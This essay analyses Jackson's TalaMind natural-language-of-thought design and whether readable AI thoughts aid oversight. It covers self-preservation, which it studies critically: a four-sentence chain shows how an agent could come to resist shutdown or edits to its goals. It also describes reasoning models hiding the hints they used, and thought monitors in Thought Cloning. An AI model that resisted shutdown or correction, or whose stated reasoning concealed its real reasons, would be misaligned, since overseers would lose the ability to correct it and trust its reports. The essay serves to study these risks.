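# Philip C. Jackson Jr. on Making Human-Level AI Beneficial and Safe

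## Jackson's work and the TalaMind design

Philip C. Jackson Jr. is an AI researcher who proposes building human-level AI that thinks in a natural language such as English. Many AI systems take in and produce English but do the processing in between in another medium, such as logical formulas or the numbers inside a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that learns from data). Jackson's design, TalaMind, does this processing in a version of English. He calls such an internal language a natural language of thought. It would let a system represent anything that people can put into words. Jackson also expects it to make the system easier to inspect and understand, which is how the design relates to safety.

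Jackson published the textbook *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* in 1974, when the field was less than twenty years old. Jackson has also worked extensively in software design and development, and founded the company TalaMind LLC. Forty years after the textbook, Jackson received a PhD from Tilburg University in the Netherlands for the thesis *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which is the basis for most of the later work. *Toward Beneficial Human-Level AI... and Beyond* (2018) took up the question of beneficial AI, meaning AI that is good for humanity and for life in general. Jackson contributed that paper to a Stanford symposium on ethics, safety and trustworthiness in intelligent agents, one of three symposia that Robophilosophy's *AI and Society* counts as highlights for the ethics of machines. In November 2019 Dover Publications published the thesis as a book,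 *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Representation and Computation of Meaning in Natural Language* (2019), which has a chapter on the future that runs from the economic effects of AI to superintelligence, or intelligence beyond the human level. Jackson (2021) gives a good short account of the design in *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning With A Natural Language of Thought*.

### What would count as human-level AI

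The best-known answer is Alan Turing's. In the usual version of the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Jackson grants that the test might help people recognise human-level AI once it existed. But it does not define intelligence, and it gives engineers no guidance on what to build. It is also an odd target, because it requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a human, when people may only need one that is human-like and that they can understand.

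Jackson instead defines human-level AI as AI with a full set of abilities, the higher-level mentalities. These include understanding natural language, imagination, creativity, curiosity, self-awareness, metacognition (thinking about thinking), reasoning about space and time, and social abilities involving emotions and values. They also include "higher-level learning", such as inventing an explanation and testing its predictions, or working out a new way to think.

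Many of these abilities depend on one another, as curiosity shows. Jackson describes human-level curiosity as the ability to ask relevant questions and understand the answers. The answer to a "how" question is a method, so to understand it a system must be able to represent procedures and think about them. A system that can do this is fairly close to writing procedures for itself. The answer to a "why" question is a cause or an intention. Understanding causes requires reasoning about physical events, while understanding intentions requires what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to treat others as having their own beliefs, desires and choices.

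Jackson identified the higher-level mentalities as things that humans could do and no AI system had yet achieved, and wrote in 2021 that no single system combined all of them robustly at the human level. That judgement predates the large language models that came into wide use from late 2022, so each item on the list would need to be checked again before applying it to current systems. If "not yet achieved by any AI system" is part of the definition of a higher-level mentality, the list also shrinks whenever AI improves, and "human-level AI" comes to mean whatever AI still cannot do. The charitable reading is that human abilities determine the list, and that the gaps in existing systems only helped Jackson to find them. In 2017 Jackson explicitly made no claim to have found them all.

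Jackson proposes design inspection to decide whether a system has the mentalities. People would read the system's code, look at the data structures it builds as it runs, and judge whether the design could in principle support the abilities on the list. A program that conversed well would still fail if its design could not support them.

Because the test concerns what a design can support in principle, two competent engineers could read the same code and disagree about whether it can support imagination, and the 2021 paper contains no scoring rule that would settle the matter. The test also suits a system full of labelled sentences much better than one full of trained numbers. Jackson acknowledges this contrast and remarks that immense neural networks may be black boxes much as our own brains are to us, but that comparison implies that people would have trouble passing a design inspection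 too.

### Three hypotheses

Jackson sums up the TalaMind approach in three hypotheses, named in the 2019 book. The *intelligence kernel* hypothesis is that a designer can build a system from a starting collection of concepts that create and modify other concepts, and that the system can in this way come to behave intelligently in some environment. Jackson likens this to "seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a system that starts small and improves itself.

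The *natural language mentalese* hypothesis ("mentalese" is a philosopher's word for a language of thought) is that the system can express those concepts in an open, extensible language that represents meaning largely through the syntax of one natural language. Jackson's language of this kind, Tala, is based on English.

Under the *multiple levels of mentality* hypothesis, the system can draw on cognitive linguistics, which studies language as part of human thinking in general. Jackson borrows tools from it, including mental spaces and conceptual blends. A mental space is a small, temporary set of assumptions used to consider, for instance, what would follow if it rained tomorrow. A conceptual blend merges two such spaces into a new idea.

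The mentalese hypothesis sets Jackson apart because it goes against a long-standing practice in AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed in 1955 to look for a formal language that corresponds to English, and in 2008 he argued that a language of thought should be based on mathematical logic. Jackson's 2017 symposium paper, *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds*, presents Tala as a response to the 1955 proposal. Short English expressions have short counterparts in Tala, as McCarthy wanted, but Tala uses English grammar.

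Jackson's case against logic is that English can express things logic cannot. Formal logic standardises certain words and phrases of natural language, so anything written in logic can also be written in English. English speakers can also be exact about one thing and vague about another at the same time. They can talk about feelings, about a man who contradicts himself, or about what one person thinks another person thinks. A system that has to understand everything people say needs a medium that can express all of it, and English already can.

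This is a good argument that English is expressive, but a weaker one that a machine can reason well with it. Researchers adopted logic in AI because it has rules of inference. English grammar has none, so other parts of a TalaMind system have to supply them. Jackson wrote in 2021 that there appeared to be no valid theoretical reason why an AI system could not use English as its language of thought, and that very few researchers had tried this directly. Even if he was right on both points, it could still be very hard to do.

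### Three levels

A system built on a TalaMind design is called a Tala agent and has three levels: linguistic, archetype and associative. Jackson adapted them from a 1995 paper on inductive inference by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. Gärdenfors called the middle level "conceptual", but Jackson renamed it because, in his view, concepts exist at all three levels.

The linguistic level holds the grammatical structures of sentences. It contains the Tala language, a "conceptual framework" and the processes that work on this framework. The framework organises the agent's concepts, including its current goals, its view of the reality around it, remembered events and imagined situations. Inside the agent, a Tala sentence stays a grammatical structure and never has to become a line of text. It can include pointers to particular word senses, so "bank" in the agent's own thoughts need not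 be ambiguous between the river and the money. Tala allows metaphors, idioms and bad grammar, since people produce all three. Jackson insists that it is not a "controlled" language, meaning a simplified English that leaves out the difficult parts.

The archetype level represents categories in forms other than sentences. A conceptual space, for example, might represent a colour as a region along dimensions like hue and brightness. Another form is a radial category, which has a central case with variants grouped around it.

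The associative level would typically handle perception and action, and it is the natural place for neural networks and for Bayesian methods, which calculate with probabilities. Jackson also allows neural networks at the two upper levels, but how they would work there is mostly unresolved. In 2017 and again in 2021, Jackson declined to prescribe methods for the archetype and associative levels, and the 2021 paper leaves the integration of neural networks to ongoing and future research. Jackson has worked out only the linguistic level in detail.

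Jackson's emphasis did change in those four years. In 2017 Jackson mentioned deep neural networks as something that the upper levels might use. By 2021 Jackson described a full TalaMind system as "neuro-symbolic", a hybrid of neural networks and explicit symbols, and gave reasons not to rely on neural networks alone. Jackson thought they could in principle reach human-level AI. But the brain has about 90 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and each neuron is far more complex than an artificial one, so simulating all this adequately might not be feasible even in this century. Children also learn by talking with people, and conventional networks are not trained that way. Finally, a mind made only of neural networks might be impossible to explain.

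Jackson was writing there about neural networks in general. The 2021 paper does not discuss large language models, which are networks trained on enormous amounts of text and can now converse, write programs and solve hard problems in English. Their success has weakened the argument from brain simulation, because they do these things without simulating neurons in a brain, but the worry about black boxes has held up much better.

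### Grain and bread

For the thesis Jackson built a prototype in which two Tala agents, Ben and Leo, act in a simulated environment and exchange Tala concepts. The screen shows a run as a series of English sentences, in effect a story. In one story, the discovery of bread, Leo has grain and Ben finds out how to turn it into food. ("Want", "think" and "imagine" are the program's labels for its own operations, and the verbs below have that sense.)

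A goal in the prototype is a structure built on the verb "want". Without the tags that mark each word as a noun or a verb, "I want to examine grain" looks like this:

```
(want (subj ?self)
      (obj (examine (subj ?self)
                    (obj grain))))
```

The outermost word is the main verb. Its subject is `?self`, a variable that stands for whichever agent has the goal. The verb's object is a second sentence with its own verb, subject and object, so a literal reading would be "I want: I examine grain". The object of a goal can be any Tala expression, including one that contains another goal, so an agent can want someone else to want something. When the program displays the structure, it replaces `?self` with the agent's name and prints an ordinary sentence.

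The agent's conceptual framework stores goals in their own slot, but goals don't cause actions by themselves. The agent acts by running executable concepts, which are Tala expressions that describe a process with steps, conditions and repetitions. A condition may be a pattern with a blank in it. For example, one of Ben's rules is that when he receives some X and has a goal to examine X, he examines it. When Leo gives him grain, the program fills the blank with "grain", finds the matching goal, and has Ben examine the grain.

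The story is a chain of such matches. Jackson gives Leo the goal that Ben should make the grain edible, and the knowledge that an agent who wants another to do something should ask. Ben starts with the goals of finding out whether people can eat grain and how to make it edible. A rule turns Ben's goal of experimenting into a request to Leo. Leo's rule for requests is to hand over what the other agent asks for if there is plenty of it and Leo wants that agent to make it edible, and both conditions hold. Then the rules for analogy apply. If grain resembles a known food, Ben imagines that what is true of the food may be true of grain. If part of the grain must be removed before people can eat it, Ben looks to the similar food for a way to remove it. Near the end, a rule that people may prefer a thick, soft version of a food to a flat one gives Ben the new goal of making thick, soft bread.

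Executable concepts can also create and change other executable concepts. In the bread story, an agent reasons about how to change its process for making bread. Because that process is an executable concept, changing it changes part of the agent's own program. Jackson calls this the groundwork for self-programming and contrasts it with the Standard Model of the Mind, a framework that John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed in 2017 as common ground for human-like cognitive systems. In their model, the memory for procedures has no direct access to itself. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Jackson reports from Rosenbloom that two existing systems, Soar and ACT-R, may have managed self-programming indirectly, by reasoning about descriptions of procedures and then creating procedures to match.

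A second story, the farmer's dilemma, illustrates theory of mind by having each agent run a small simulation of what the other may think and do.

It is unclear how much Ben discovered, because Jackson wrote every concept in the simulation beforehand, as he openly states in the 2021 paper. The rule about thick, soft food and flat food has few uses outside baking, and he wrote it knowing how the story would end. The demonstration does show that structures modelled on English can hold goals, trigger rules and carry a line of reasoning that a person can follow step by step. An appendix to the book traces the processing over more than twenty pages. But the demonstration offers little evidence for the intelligence kernel hypothesis, which requires agents to develop useful concepts that nobody gave them.

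The prototype also handles goals in a limited way. It deletes a goal once the agent has satisfied it, but it does not recognize when satisfying one goal also satisfies another, or drop goals that have become pointless. Jackson left those functions out because earlier research had already studied them. In 2017 Jackson called the system far from ready for real-world use and wrote that much work remained before a functioning TalaMind system could program itself. A complete Tala would need many thousands of word senses, and Jackson estimated that developing a syntax for all of English could occupy several researchers. As of 2021 Jackson still listed experiments comparing Tala agents with people or other AI systems as future work.

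## Why thinking in natural language might make AI easier to understand and guide

People can follow the bread story because the agents' goals and rules are close to ordinary sentences. A full TalaMind system would hold far more of these sentences, about far more serious matters. The hope is that people could still read them, and could use what they learn to keep the system's behaviour ethical. In steps, the argument is this:

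1. Natural language can express the full range of human thoughts, including thoughts about goals and values.
2. An AI system can use a natural language internally, without translating it into formal logic.
3. People can read the structures that result.
4. So people can understand the system's reasoning and give it ethical guidance.

Jackson states the first three steps in the 2021 paper on goal reasoning. The fourth is a reconstruction that connects two remarks he leaves unconnected in that paper. One is that a human-level AI should be more open to inspection than a black box. The other is that it will need to understand ethical values, rules and principles in order to share human goals. The obvious connection is that if people can see how a system arrived at a bad ethical judgement, they can look for the mistaken belief or rule behind it and correct that in English. Otherwise they can only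 penalise the bad result and hope that the right thing changes inside the system.

Jackson supports the first step by pointing out that people use words to tell each other about their goals, and could arguably put into words whatever they convey by gestures or diagrams. So it may be enough for an engineer to represent what people can say about their goals, including awkward cases such as "X wants to have his cake and eat it, too", without knowing how the brain stores them. Jackson calls part of the claim a tautology, since any new kind of goal reasoning that researchers discuss in future papers will be one they managed to write down.

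But the tautology covers only what people can put into words. Most people recognise a cruel joke more reliably than they can define one, and a good deal of moral judgement seems to work like this. In a TalaMind system, this recognition would probably happen in the two levels below language, where neural networks may do much of the processing. If so, some of the system's values would be in the parts that are hardest to read.

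### Black boxes and formal logic

Jackson chooses English partly because he rejects two alternatives. One is relying on neural networks alone, which risks producing a black box. He would therefore combine neural networks with methods that support explanations in English, and let the system work without them where it doesn't need them.

The other alternative is to rely on formal logic alone. AI researchers have traditionally treated English sentences as external data. Their programs translate a sentence into a formal language such as predicate calculus (a notation for objects, their properties and their relations), reason in that notation, and translate the answer back. Jackson thinks this gives up too much of English's flexibility. One of his examples is a sentence about two parties with compatible goals. A logician has to decide what "compatible" means before a program can infer anything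 from the sentence, whereas a system that reasons in English can put off that decision.

This flexibility has both advantages and drawbacks for safety. "Do not take unreasonable risks with people's lives" is easy to write in Tala, but somebody or something still has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Designers who use logic instead have to address that question early.

McCarthy favored logic. *The Well-Designed Child* (McCarthy 1997; published in a journal in 2008) starts from the idea that evolution has equipped children with structures for understanding the world, such as an expectation that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. McCarthy wanted to design such structures for robots, including a language of thought. Jackson's thesis discusses the article's case for logic, among other objections to TalaMind.

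The notation itself shows what McCarthy had in mind. McCarthy (2007), in slides also titled *The Well-Designed Child*, sketched a "logical robot child" and wrote one of a child's beliefs like this:

```
Value(Beliefs(Child1, S0), Color(Block1)) = Red
```

Logic can handle a simple case of thoughts about what other people think, though Jackson gives such thoughts as one of his examples of what English handles well and logic does not. A program can record that the colour of Block1 is red in the context of what Child1 believes in situation S0, even if the real block is blue. It can then enter that context, reason as though the block were red, and leave without adopting the mistaken belief. The logic is also quite readable once someone has explained the symbols.

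McCarthy admitted that this settled little. He described his slides as "not even a sketch of a design" and acknowledged that natural kinds, such as lemons, have no exact definition in terms of what we can observe. That is close to Jackson's complaint, and "happy" and "fair" are surely harder to define this way than "lemon".

Another attraction of logic is that it allows proof. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed writing an ethical code in a formal logic of obligation and permission. A robot would act only when it could prove that the code permitted the action. They also wanted the system to be able to explain every such proof in ordinary English, so they shared Jackson's aim of making machine ethics understandable. But their robot would make its decisions by logical proof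 and use English to explain them.

TalaMind offers no such guarantee. A person can read a chain of Tala sentences and find it reasonable, but there is no general procedure for checking that each sentence follows from the last. However, a proof can be valid even if the robot's description of the patient is wrong or the code permits something dreadful. The two approaches could also work together, since Jackson's architecture allows predicate calculus and other formal languages alongside Tala. An agent could deliberate in English and submit its final choice to a logical check. This would require someone to translate English into logic, which Jackson hoped to avoid, but only for a small set of rules.

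### Whether English can do the work

The second step, the claim that a system can think in English without translating it, is more ambitious than the first. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe the philosophical idea behind "mentalese" as a thesis about the structure of mental representations. It belongs to a family of theories that treat much of cognition as formal computations over such representations. Someone can accept both the thesis and this view of cognition and still doubt that the language of thought is English.

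There is also good evidence that some thinking needs no language. McCarthy's slides describe an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-old babies, who are too young to think about collisions in sentences. One group watched an object go behind a screen and a second object come out, timed as if the first had struck it. The control group saw nothing. The experimenters then took the screen away. Sometimes the first object hit the second, and sometimes it stopped short and the second moved off anyway. The control babies looked at both versions equally long, but the first group looked longer at the version without a collision, apparently because it surprised them.

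*From Word Models to World Models* (2023) uses evidence about infants and animals to argue that thought is distinct from language. It proposes translating English into a separate language for modelling the world with probabilities, and reasoning in that language, which is nearly the reverse of Jackson's plan.

The success of large language models has also given Jackson some support. According to *Language and Thought* (2025), the only AI systems that reason powerfully across many domains are those trained extensively on natural language, and no other neural network comes close. The paper's explanation is that a word like "debt" compresses a complicated situation into one small unit, and reasoning with such units takes far less computation than reasoning about every detail.

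This makes English look like a good medium for general reasoning, which is more than Jackson could show in 2021. It doesn't show that a system can do all its reasoning in English, but Jackson doesn't require that. He allows special notations for mathematics, physics and chemistry, and other symbolic languages for tasks such as matching and interpreting sentences. He claims that English sentences would be the system's general, high-level thoughts. How much of the system people could read would depend on how much of its work happened at that level.

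### "My goal is for John to be happy"

Jackson expects that if a Tala agent had this goal, scientists would inspect the goal with software tools, much as programmers examine the data in any running program.

Pointers in the sentence might show the engineer which John it concerns and which sense of "happy" it uses. The sentence's location would matter too, because Tala agents can hold goals inside imagined situations as well as in their view of the real one. "I want John to suffer" is alarming as a current goal but harmless in a story about a villain. With suitable records, the engineer could also find out which process created the goal and which actions it had led to. Even the agent's internal discussion can be inspected in Jackson's prototype, because the agent's parts communicate by exchanging Tala concepts, which simulates talking to oneself.

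It is harder to find out what the agent would count as John being happy. The pointer leads to a word sense, which connects to further sentences, perhaps that happy people smile and seldom complain. The words in those sentences connect to others, until the chain reaches something outside language, such as a category or a neural network that classifies faces. An agent that relied on such a network might satisfy its goal by getting John to smile for the camera, or by keeping him away from anyone he could complain to, even though the sentence in its memory would be the same one a kind friend might have.

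Jackson raises this problem himself, using this example. "Representing syntax is not the same as understanding semantics", he writes, especially where the meaning involves subjective things such as emotions. An AI system will understand the goal only as far as it understands human happiness, and he suggests that this might require feeling it. He adds that the limitation affects all AI systems. This is a fair defence of TalaMind against its rivals, but the limitation still makes it harder to get from reading an agent's thoughts to understanding them, because a human reader automatically supplies the human meaning of "happy" and may not notice that the agent's is different.

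A second problem is that an agent could represent a value without holding it. Goals in the prototype don't cause actions by themselves, so an agent could store "I want John to be happy" and never act on it. It could also store "Lying is wrong" but have no process that looks up this sentence before the agent speaks. The engineer would have to check which processes use the value and which goals override it. A TalaMind system would at least make this check possible, since those processes are also written in Tala at the linguistic level.

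The same goes for guidance. Typing a new moral principle into the agent's memory would be easy, but getting it to govern the agent's behaviour would mean connecting it to the processes that choose actions, and then finding out whether the agent applies its words as people do. So the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. The sentences must also cause the behaviour and mean roughly the same to the agent as to us.

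### Thought Cloning

Researchers have tested part of this idea with neural networks. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed training agents to imitate what people think as well as what they do, and argued that agents that think in human language would be safer. One of their examples is a self-driving car that thinks of running a red light to save its passenger time. Anyone monitoring its thoughts could stop the car before it ran the light.

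Their agent has a Thought Generator and an Action Generator. At each step, the Thought Generator writes a short English sentence based on the mission, the agent's observations and its earlier thoughts. The Action Generator then selects a move based on that sentence, the mission and the observations. Training reduces the errors of both parts, and errors in the thoughts count double.

Hu and Clune ran their experiments in BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms with coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and receives missions in English, such as finding one object and putting it next to another. To create a million demonstrations for training, Hu and Clune used a hand-coded program that solves the mazes and converted its internal states into sentences like "open red door to explore". The training data included no human thoughts, although the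 paper's subtitle refers to imitating human thinking.

The agents trained on thoughts learned faster than agents trained only to copy actions, and they performed better by the end of training. A nearly identical network that wasn't trained on thoughts did worse, so the model's extra size didn't explain the difference. The advantage grew as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

After training, the researchers tested safety by declaring three behaviours unsafe: touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission asked for. A monitor stopped the agent whenever its thoughts showed that it was about to do the forbidden act. This removed almost all the unsafe behaviour without changing the network. In a separate test, the agents nearly always stated non-movement actions before taking them, even in unfamiliar mazes.

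Readable thoughts also helped Hu and Clune repair the system. Early agents did well in training but later got stuck, switching back and forth between wrong plans. Hu and Clune could see the cause by reading the agents' thoughts. The agents had always received perfect thoughts during training, so they had never practised recovering from a bad one. The researchers fixed this by gradually withdrawing the perfect thoughts.

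The most useful result for Jackson's argument is that the sentences the agent thinks in steered its behaviour. The Action Generator also sees the mission and the maze, so it could in principle have ignored the sentences and worked out its own moves. But when Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with correct ones from the maze-solving program, success rose to nearly perfect even on the hardest mazes.

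Still, "pick up the ball" is a very easy thought to monitor, because it names the act, and the act is either forbidden or not. BabyAI doesn't require judgments such as whether John is happy. Hu and Clune warned against treating the method as a complete safety solution, and noted that agents trained on human thinking could learn human failings, including false but persuasive rationalisations.

### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

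Language models now routinely write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare that reasoning with what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

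When the models used a hint, they usually did not say so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, and both did so less often on harder questions. More training with rewards for correct answers helped at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. These models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better or worse, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between how often the models used hints and how often they acknowledged them. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have misunderstood why the model answered as it did.

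This hardly counts against the TalaMind prototype. A language model computes with numbers. The text it writes can influence what comes next, but the network can also reach an answer by a route that never appears in the text. In the prototype, Ben's rules operate on his sentences, and Jackson built no hidden second route. If someone deletes Ben's goal of examining the grain, the rule that depends on it no longer fires.

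A full system would be harder to understand, because it could contain neural networks at every level. If a perception network produced the sentence "John is dangerous", an engineer could trace everything the agent then did with that sentence, but the reason it appeared would lie in the network. The same would be true if a network selected which executable concept to run. Anyone building a TalaMind system today would also be tempted to let a language model supply the vocabulary and grammar that Tala still lacks, and the results of Chen and colleagues would then apply almost fully to that component. The natural test, taken from Thought Cloning, is to change a sentence and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

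The volume of thoughts to inspect is a further problem. Even the short bread story has a long trace. Jackson's comparison with ordinary programming is apt, but programmers can inspect every variable in their programs and are still often puzzled by what the programs do. People would need tools to search and summarise a human-level system's thoughts, and they would have to trust those tools too.

### What readability might cost

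If readable thoughts made a system much less capable, developers would have a reason to give them up. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, reports such a loss of capability. Two simulated agents start in corners of a 5 × 5 grid and must both reach a treasure. Each can see its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and sends one of four symbols at every step. In one condition, the agents learn how to use the symbols themselves. In the other, a fixed rule makes each symbol stand for the direction of the treasure from the sender.

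Over the last 100 of 500 training rounds, the agents that learned their own code took 28.7 steps on average, and those with the fixed code took 43.2. The agents with the learned code therefore needed about a third fewer steps. (Zhang's conclusion mistakenly says "50.5% fewer", but that is how many more steps the agents with the fixed code needed.) The learned code was also harder to interpret. A program trained to infer an agent's situation from its symbols was right 58% of the time, compared with 100% for the fixed code and 25% by chance. Zhang concludes that forcing AI systems to express themselves in human terms may be inefficient and distort what they compute, which would be a problem for safety methods that depend on reading what the systems express.

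The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. Its code has four symbols for four directions, which is far simpler than English, as Zhang partly acknowledges by calling it a stand-in for a language-like system. The symbols are also messages between agents, so the experiment doesn't test the medium in which either agent reasons. The task doesn't require messages either, because no square is more than eight moves from a corner and each agent could walk to the treasure and wait there. Both groups were far slower than that, even allowing for the random moves included in training, which suggests that they had learned the task badly. Zhang also reports an entropy (a measure of variety) of 2.6 bits for the learned code, which is impossible because four symbols allow at most 2 bits.

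In Thought Cloning, by contrast, agents became more capable when they learned to produce sentences, though again in a toy world. Neither result is much evidence of how far English would limit a human-level system. Jackson's exceptions for mathematics and the sciences better indicate where English would be limiting. A chemist gains a great deal by writing a formula instead of a paragraph, and other chemists can still read it. A notation the system invented for its own use might bring a similar gain, but people would first have to learn it.

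## Self-preservation, risk and superintelligence

Readable thoughts could help people find a dangerous goal in a TalaMind system, but they still have to decide which goals and motives the system should have. Jackson addressed that question in the 2018 symposium paper and the 2019 book. Nobody has built a Tala agent with the full set of higher-level mentalities, so his claims about how one would behave are predictions. The symposium was a suitable place for them because its organizer, the research association AAAI, encourages speculative work and work in progress at these meetings (AAAI, 2018).

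### Human-like, but not human-identical

Jackson calls the Turing Test's target "human-identical AI". He prefers a machine that is human-like and understandable, partly for safety reasons. In a 2021 summary of the 2018 paper, he wrote that this choice may even be important for making AI beneficial.

A machine that had to pass for human would need to hide every way in which it differs from us. It would pause before doing easy arithmetic and invent a childhood when someone asked about one, so its designers would be making it good at deceiving people. A faithful copy of a human mind would also have human motives, and we might not want a powerful machine to have some of these, such as ambition or resentment of people who give orders.

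Deciding which human features to keep is difficult. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) argue that human goals, including the mental systems behind our ethics, depend on the environments in which our species developed, and that most possible minds have nothing like them. If so, an AI would not fear death unless its designers gave it something like that fear. This helps Jackson's case, but it also means that an AI would not be kind by default.

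Jackson seems to accept this, since he wants human-level AI to share human values. He adds that it would need some understanding of emotions, because emotions affect which goals people adopt and prioritize. He points to existing research by psychologists and computer scientists for ways to achieve this. His AI would therefore resemble us in its values and concepts but not in some of its drives. Nobody knows whether the two can be separated so cleanly, since human compassion, for example, may depend on having felt pain and fear.

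Other researchers have given emotion a more central role. Jackson's paper appears in dblp's listing for the *AAAI Spring Symposia 2018* alongside one by Mark Waser and David Kelley, who propose in their title a "Human-Like Emotion-Driven Conscious Moral Mind" for the sake of safety.

### Artificial consciousness

Jackson agrees with some sceptics of AI that a system with no awareness of itself or of what it is doing cannot have human-level intelligence. He therefore includes a kind of consciousness among the higher-level mentalities. Jackson defined it in 2017 by adapting the "axioms of being conscious" that the researchers Aleksander and Morton had published ten years earlier. A system that achieves artificial consciousness should demonstrate observation of:

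1. an external environment;
2. itself in relation to that environment;
3. its internal thoughts;
4. time, meaning the present, the past and potential futures;
5. hypothetical or imaginative thoughts;
6. its own observations, which Jackson calls reflective observation.

To observe something in this sense, a TalaMind system has to represent it and process the representation. For example, "Leo has grain" could record an observation of the environment, and "I noticed that Leo has grain" could record the system's observation that it had noticed this.

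Under this definition, engineers can look for artificial consciousness by inspecting a system's design, but the definition is also fairly easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner may map a room, mark its own position on the map, plan a route and log its errors, and a programmer could add a second log that records each entry in the first. The machine would then have a primitive version of most items on the list, yet few people would call it conscious. Jackson could answer that human-level intelligence requires far richer observations and that the system has to do something with them. In 2021 he wrote that goal reasoning would help an AI to be "more than a passive observer of its thoughts and environment". But his definition sets no minimum for how rich the observations must be.

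Jackson does not claim that a system with all six would have subjective experience, and he says in the book that symbolic consciousness is not the same as human consciousness. He still expects the topic to matter to other scientists, and thinks they may require some form of artificial consciousness before they agree that an AI has a human-level mind. The Standard Model of the Mind leaves out a reflective architecture because its contributors reached no consensus on one.

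### Self-preservation

Jackson says in the book that an AI's concept of self-preservation would differ from ours. A robot that copies its memories to another computer every night could enter a burning building to rescue a child and at worst lose a day's memories. Several copies of it could run at once, with none of them clearly the original. Humans also inherit a fear of death from evolution, whereas a Tala agent would have only the attitudes toward its own end that its designers gave it or that it worked out for itself.

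Unfortunately, it might well work out an attitude that its designers didn't want. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that self-preservation is useful for achieving almost any goal, so a capable system may adopt it as a means even if nobody has given it a fear of death. A Tala agent could get there in four sentences:

1. I want John to be happy.
2. If someone switches me off, I cannot make John happy.
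3. If I want X and Y would prevent X, then I want to prevent Y.
4. So I want to prevent anyone from switching me off.

The third sentence is an ordinary rule of planning, and an agent probably couldn't do anything complicated without some version of it. The bread story includes a similar rule, since Leo knows that if he cannot do something himself, he could want someone else to do it. The second sentence requires only that the agent represent itself in relation to its surroundings and consider possible futures, and both abilities are on the list for artificial consciousness. So the self-awareness that Jackson considers necessary for human-level AI also gives an agent most of what it needs to resist its own shutdown.

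A different concept of the self might not help much. An agent with backups may not care which computer it runs on, because a copy could look after John just as well. But the copy will do so only if it has the same goal, so by Omohundro and Bostrom's argument the agent has a strong reason to protect that goal. It might let engineers dismantle its body but resist when they tried to edit "I want John to be happy". That would be awkward for Jackson, who wants thoughts to be readable largely so that people can correct them.

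Still, the argument is about what is useful for most goals, and designers have some choice about which goals they write. Tala goals can refer to what other people want, so a designer could write "I want people to decide whether I keep running". An agent with that goal would defeat it by disabling the off switch. But it might try to persuade people to keep it running, because the goal doesn't specify how they should decide. The designer would also have to make sure this goal outranked John's happiness when the two conflicted.

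TalaMind's advantage here is that the system would probably contain the fourth sentence in written form, so an engineer could search for others like it before the agent acted on them. I expect this to work much less well if a neural network in the system had learned from experience that avoiding the switch leads to more success, because there might be no such sentence to find.

### Whether switching it off would be wrong

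If artificial consciousness involves no experience, switching off a Tala agent harms nobody, and the agent's sentence "I do not want to stop" is just another data structure. This view depends on the difference between symbolic and human consciousness, and Jackson discusses a counter-argument based on the physical symbol system hypothesis. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

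One could use this hypothesis to counter that if manipulating symbols is enough for everything human minds do, and being conscious is one of those things, then manipulating the right symbols is enough for consciousness.

But Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about intelligent action. A system might act exactly as a conscious person does without feeling anything, so someone can accept the hypothesis and still hold that Tala agents have no experiences. This reply shows only that the two views are compatible. A philosopher who thinks consciousness is processing information in the right way would say that an agent could be conscious if it made all six kinds of observation well enough, and Jackson's definition gives no way to refute this.

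Jackson suggests that an AI might have to feel happiness to understand it, which makes the problem harder. If he is right, we could switch off an agent without feelings with a clear conscience, but it would have a poorer grasp of the values we want it to share. Giving it feelings might help it understand us better, but shutting it down would then start to look like killing it.

The book also discusses acting as if robots were fully conscious, and how to avoid artificial slavery. If people cannot tell whether a machine has experiences, treating it considerately seems a small burden for the sake of avoiding cruelty. The downside is greater if this makes them hesitate to switch off a dangerous machine.

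Agents that imagine other minds, as Ben and Leo do in the farmer's dilemma, raise a stranger problem. If symbolic processing can be conscious, a sufficiently detailed simulation of Ben inside Leo might be conscious too, and Leo would end a mind whenever he stopped thinking about Ben. This is not a concern for the prototype, which uses only a handful of sentences, but a human-level system might constantly simulate people in great detail.

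### Economic risks and the case for needing human-level AI

Artificial slavery is an economic problem as well as a moral one, because much of the profit from human-level AI would come from machines that work without wages and cannot resign. Jackson discusses economic benefits of AI as well as risks, and his definition of human-level AI suggests why the risks could be severe. When a machine takes over one kind of work, people can often move to another, but a human-level AI could learn that work too. Once it cost less than a human worker's wage, many people would have no other work to move to. Some customers would still want a human teacher or musician. The extra output could also make everyone richer, but that depends on how the owners of the machines share the proceeds, or on whether governments make them share.

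Jackson argues that human-level AI may be necessary for humanity's survival and prosperity, despite its risks. This is a much stronger claim than saying it would be useful. To establish it, someone would have to identify a threat that people could not survive with their own intelligence and more specialised tools. Vaccine design and asteroid tracking are weak examples, because a program can help with either without curiosity or self-awareness. Better examples are problems that involve many fields and depend on what people want, such as keeping the peace between countries with terrible weapons. A system that could not reason about human goals would be of limited use for these problems. Even so, it is hard to show that human negotiators with good tools would fail.

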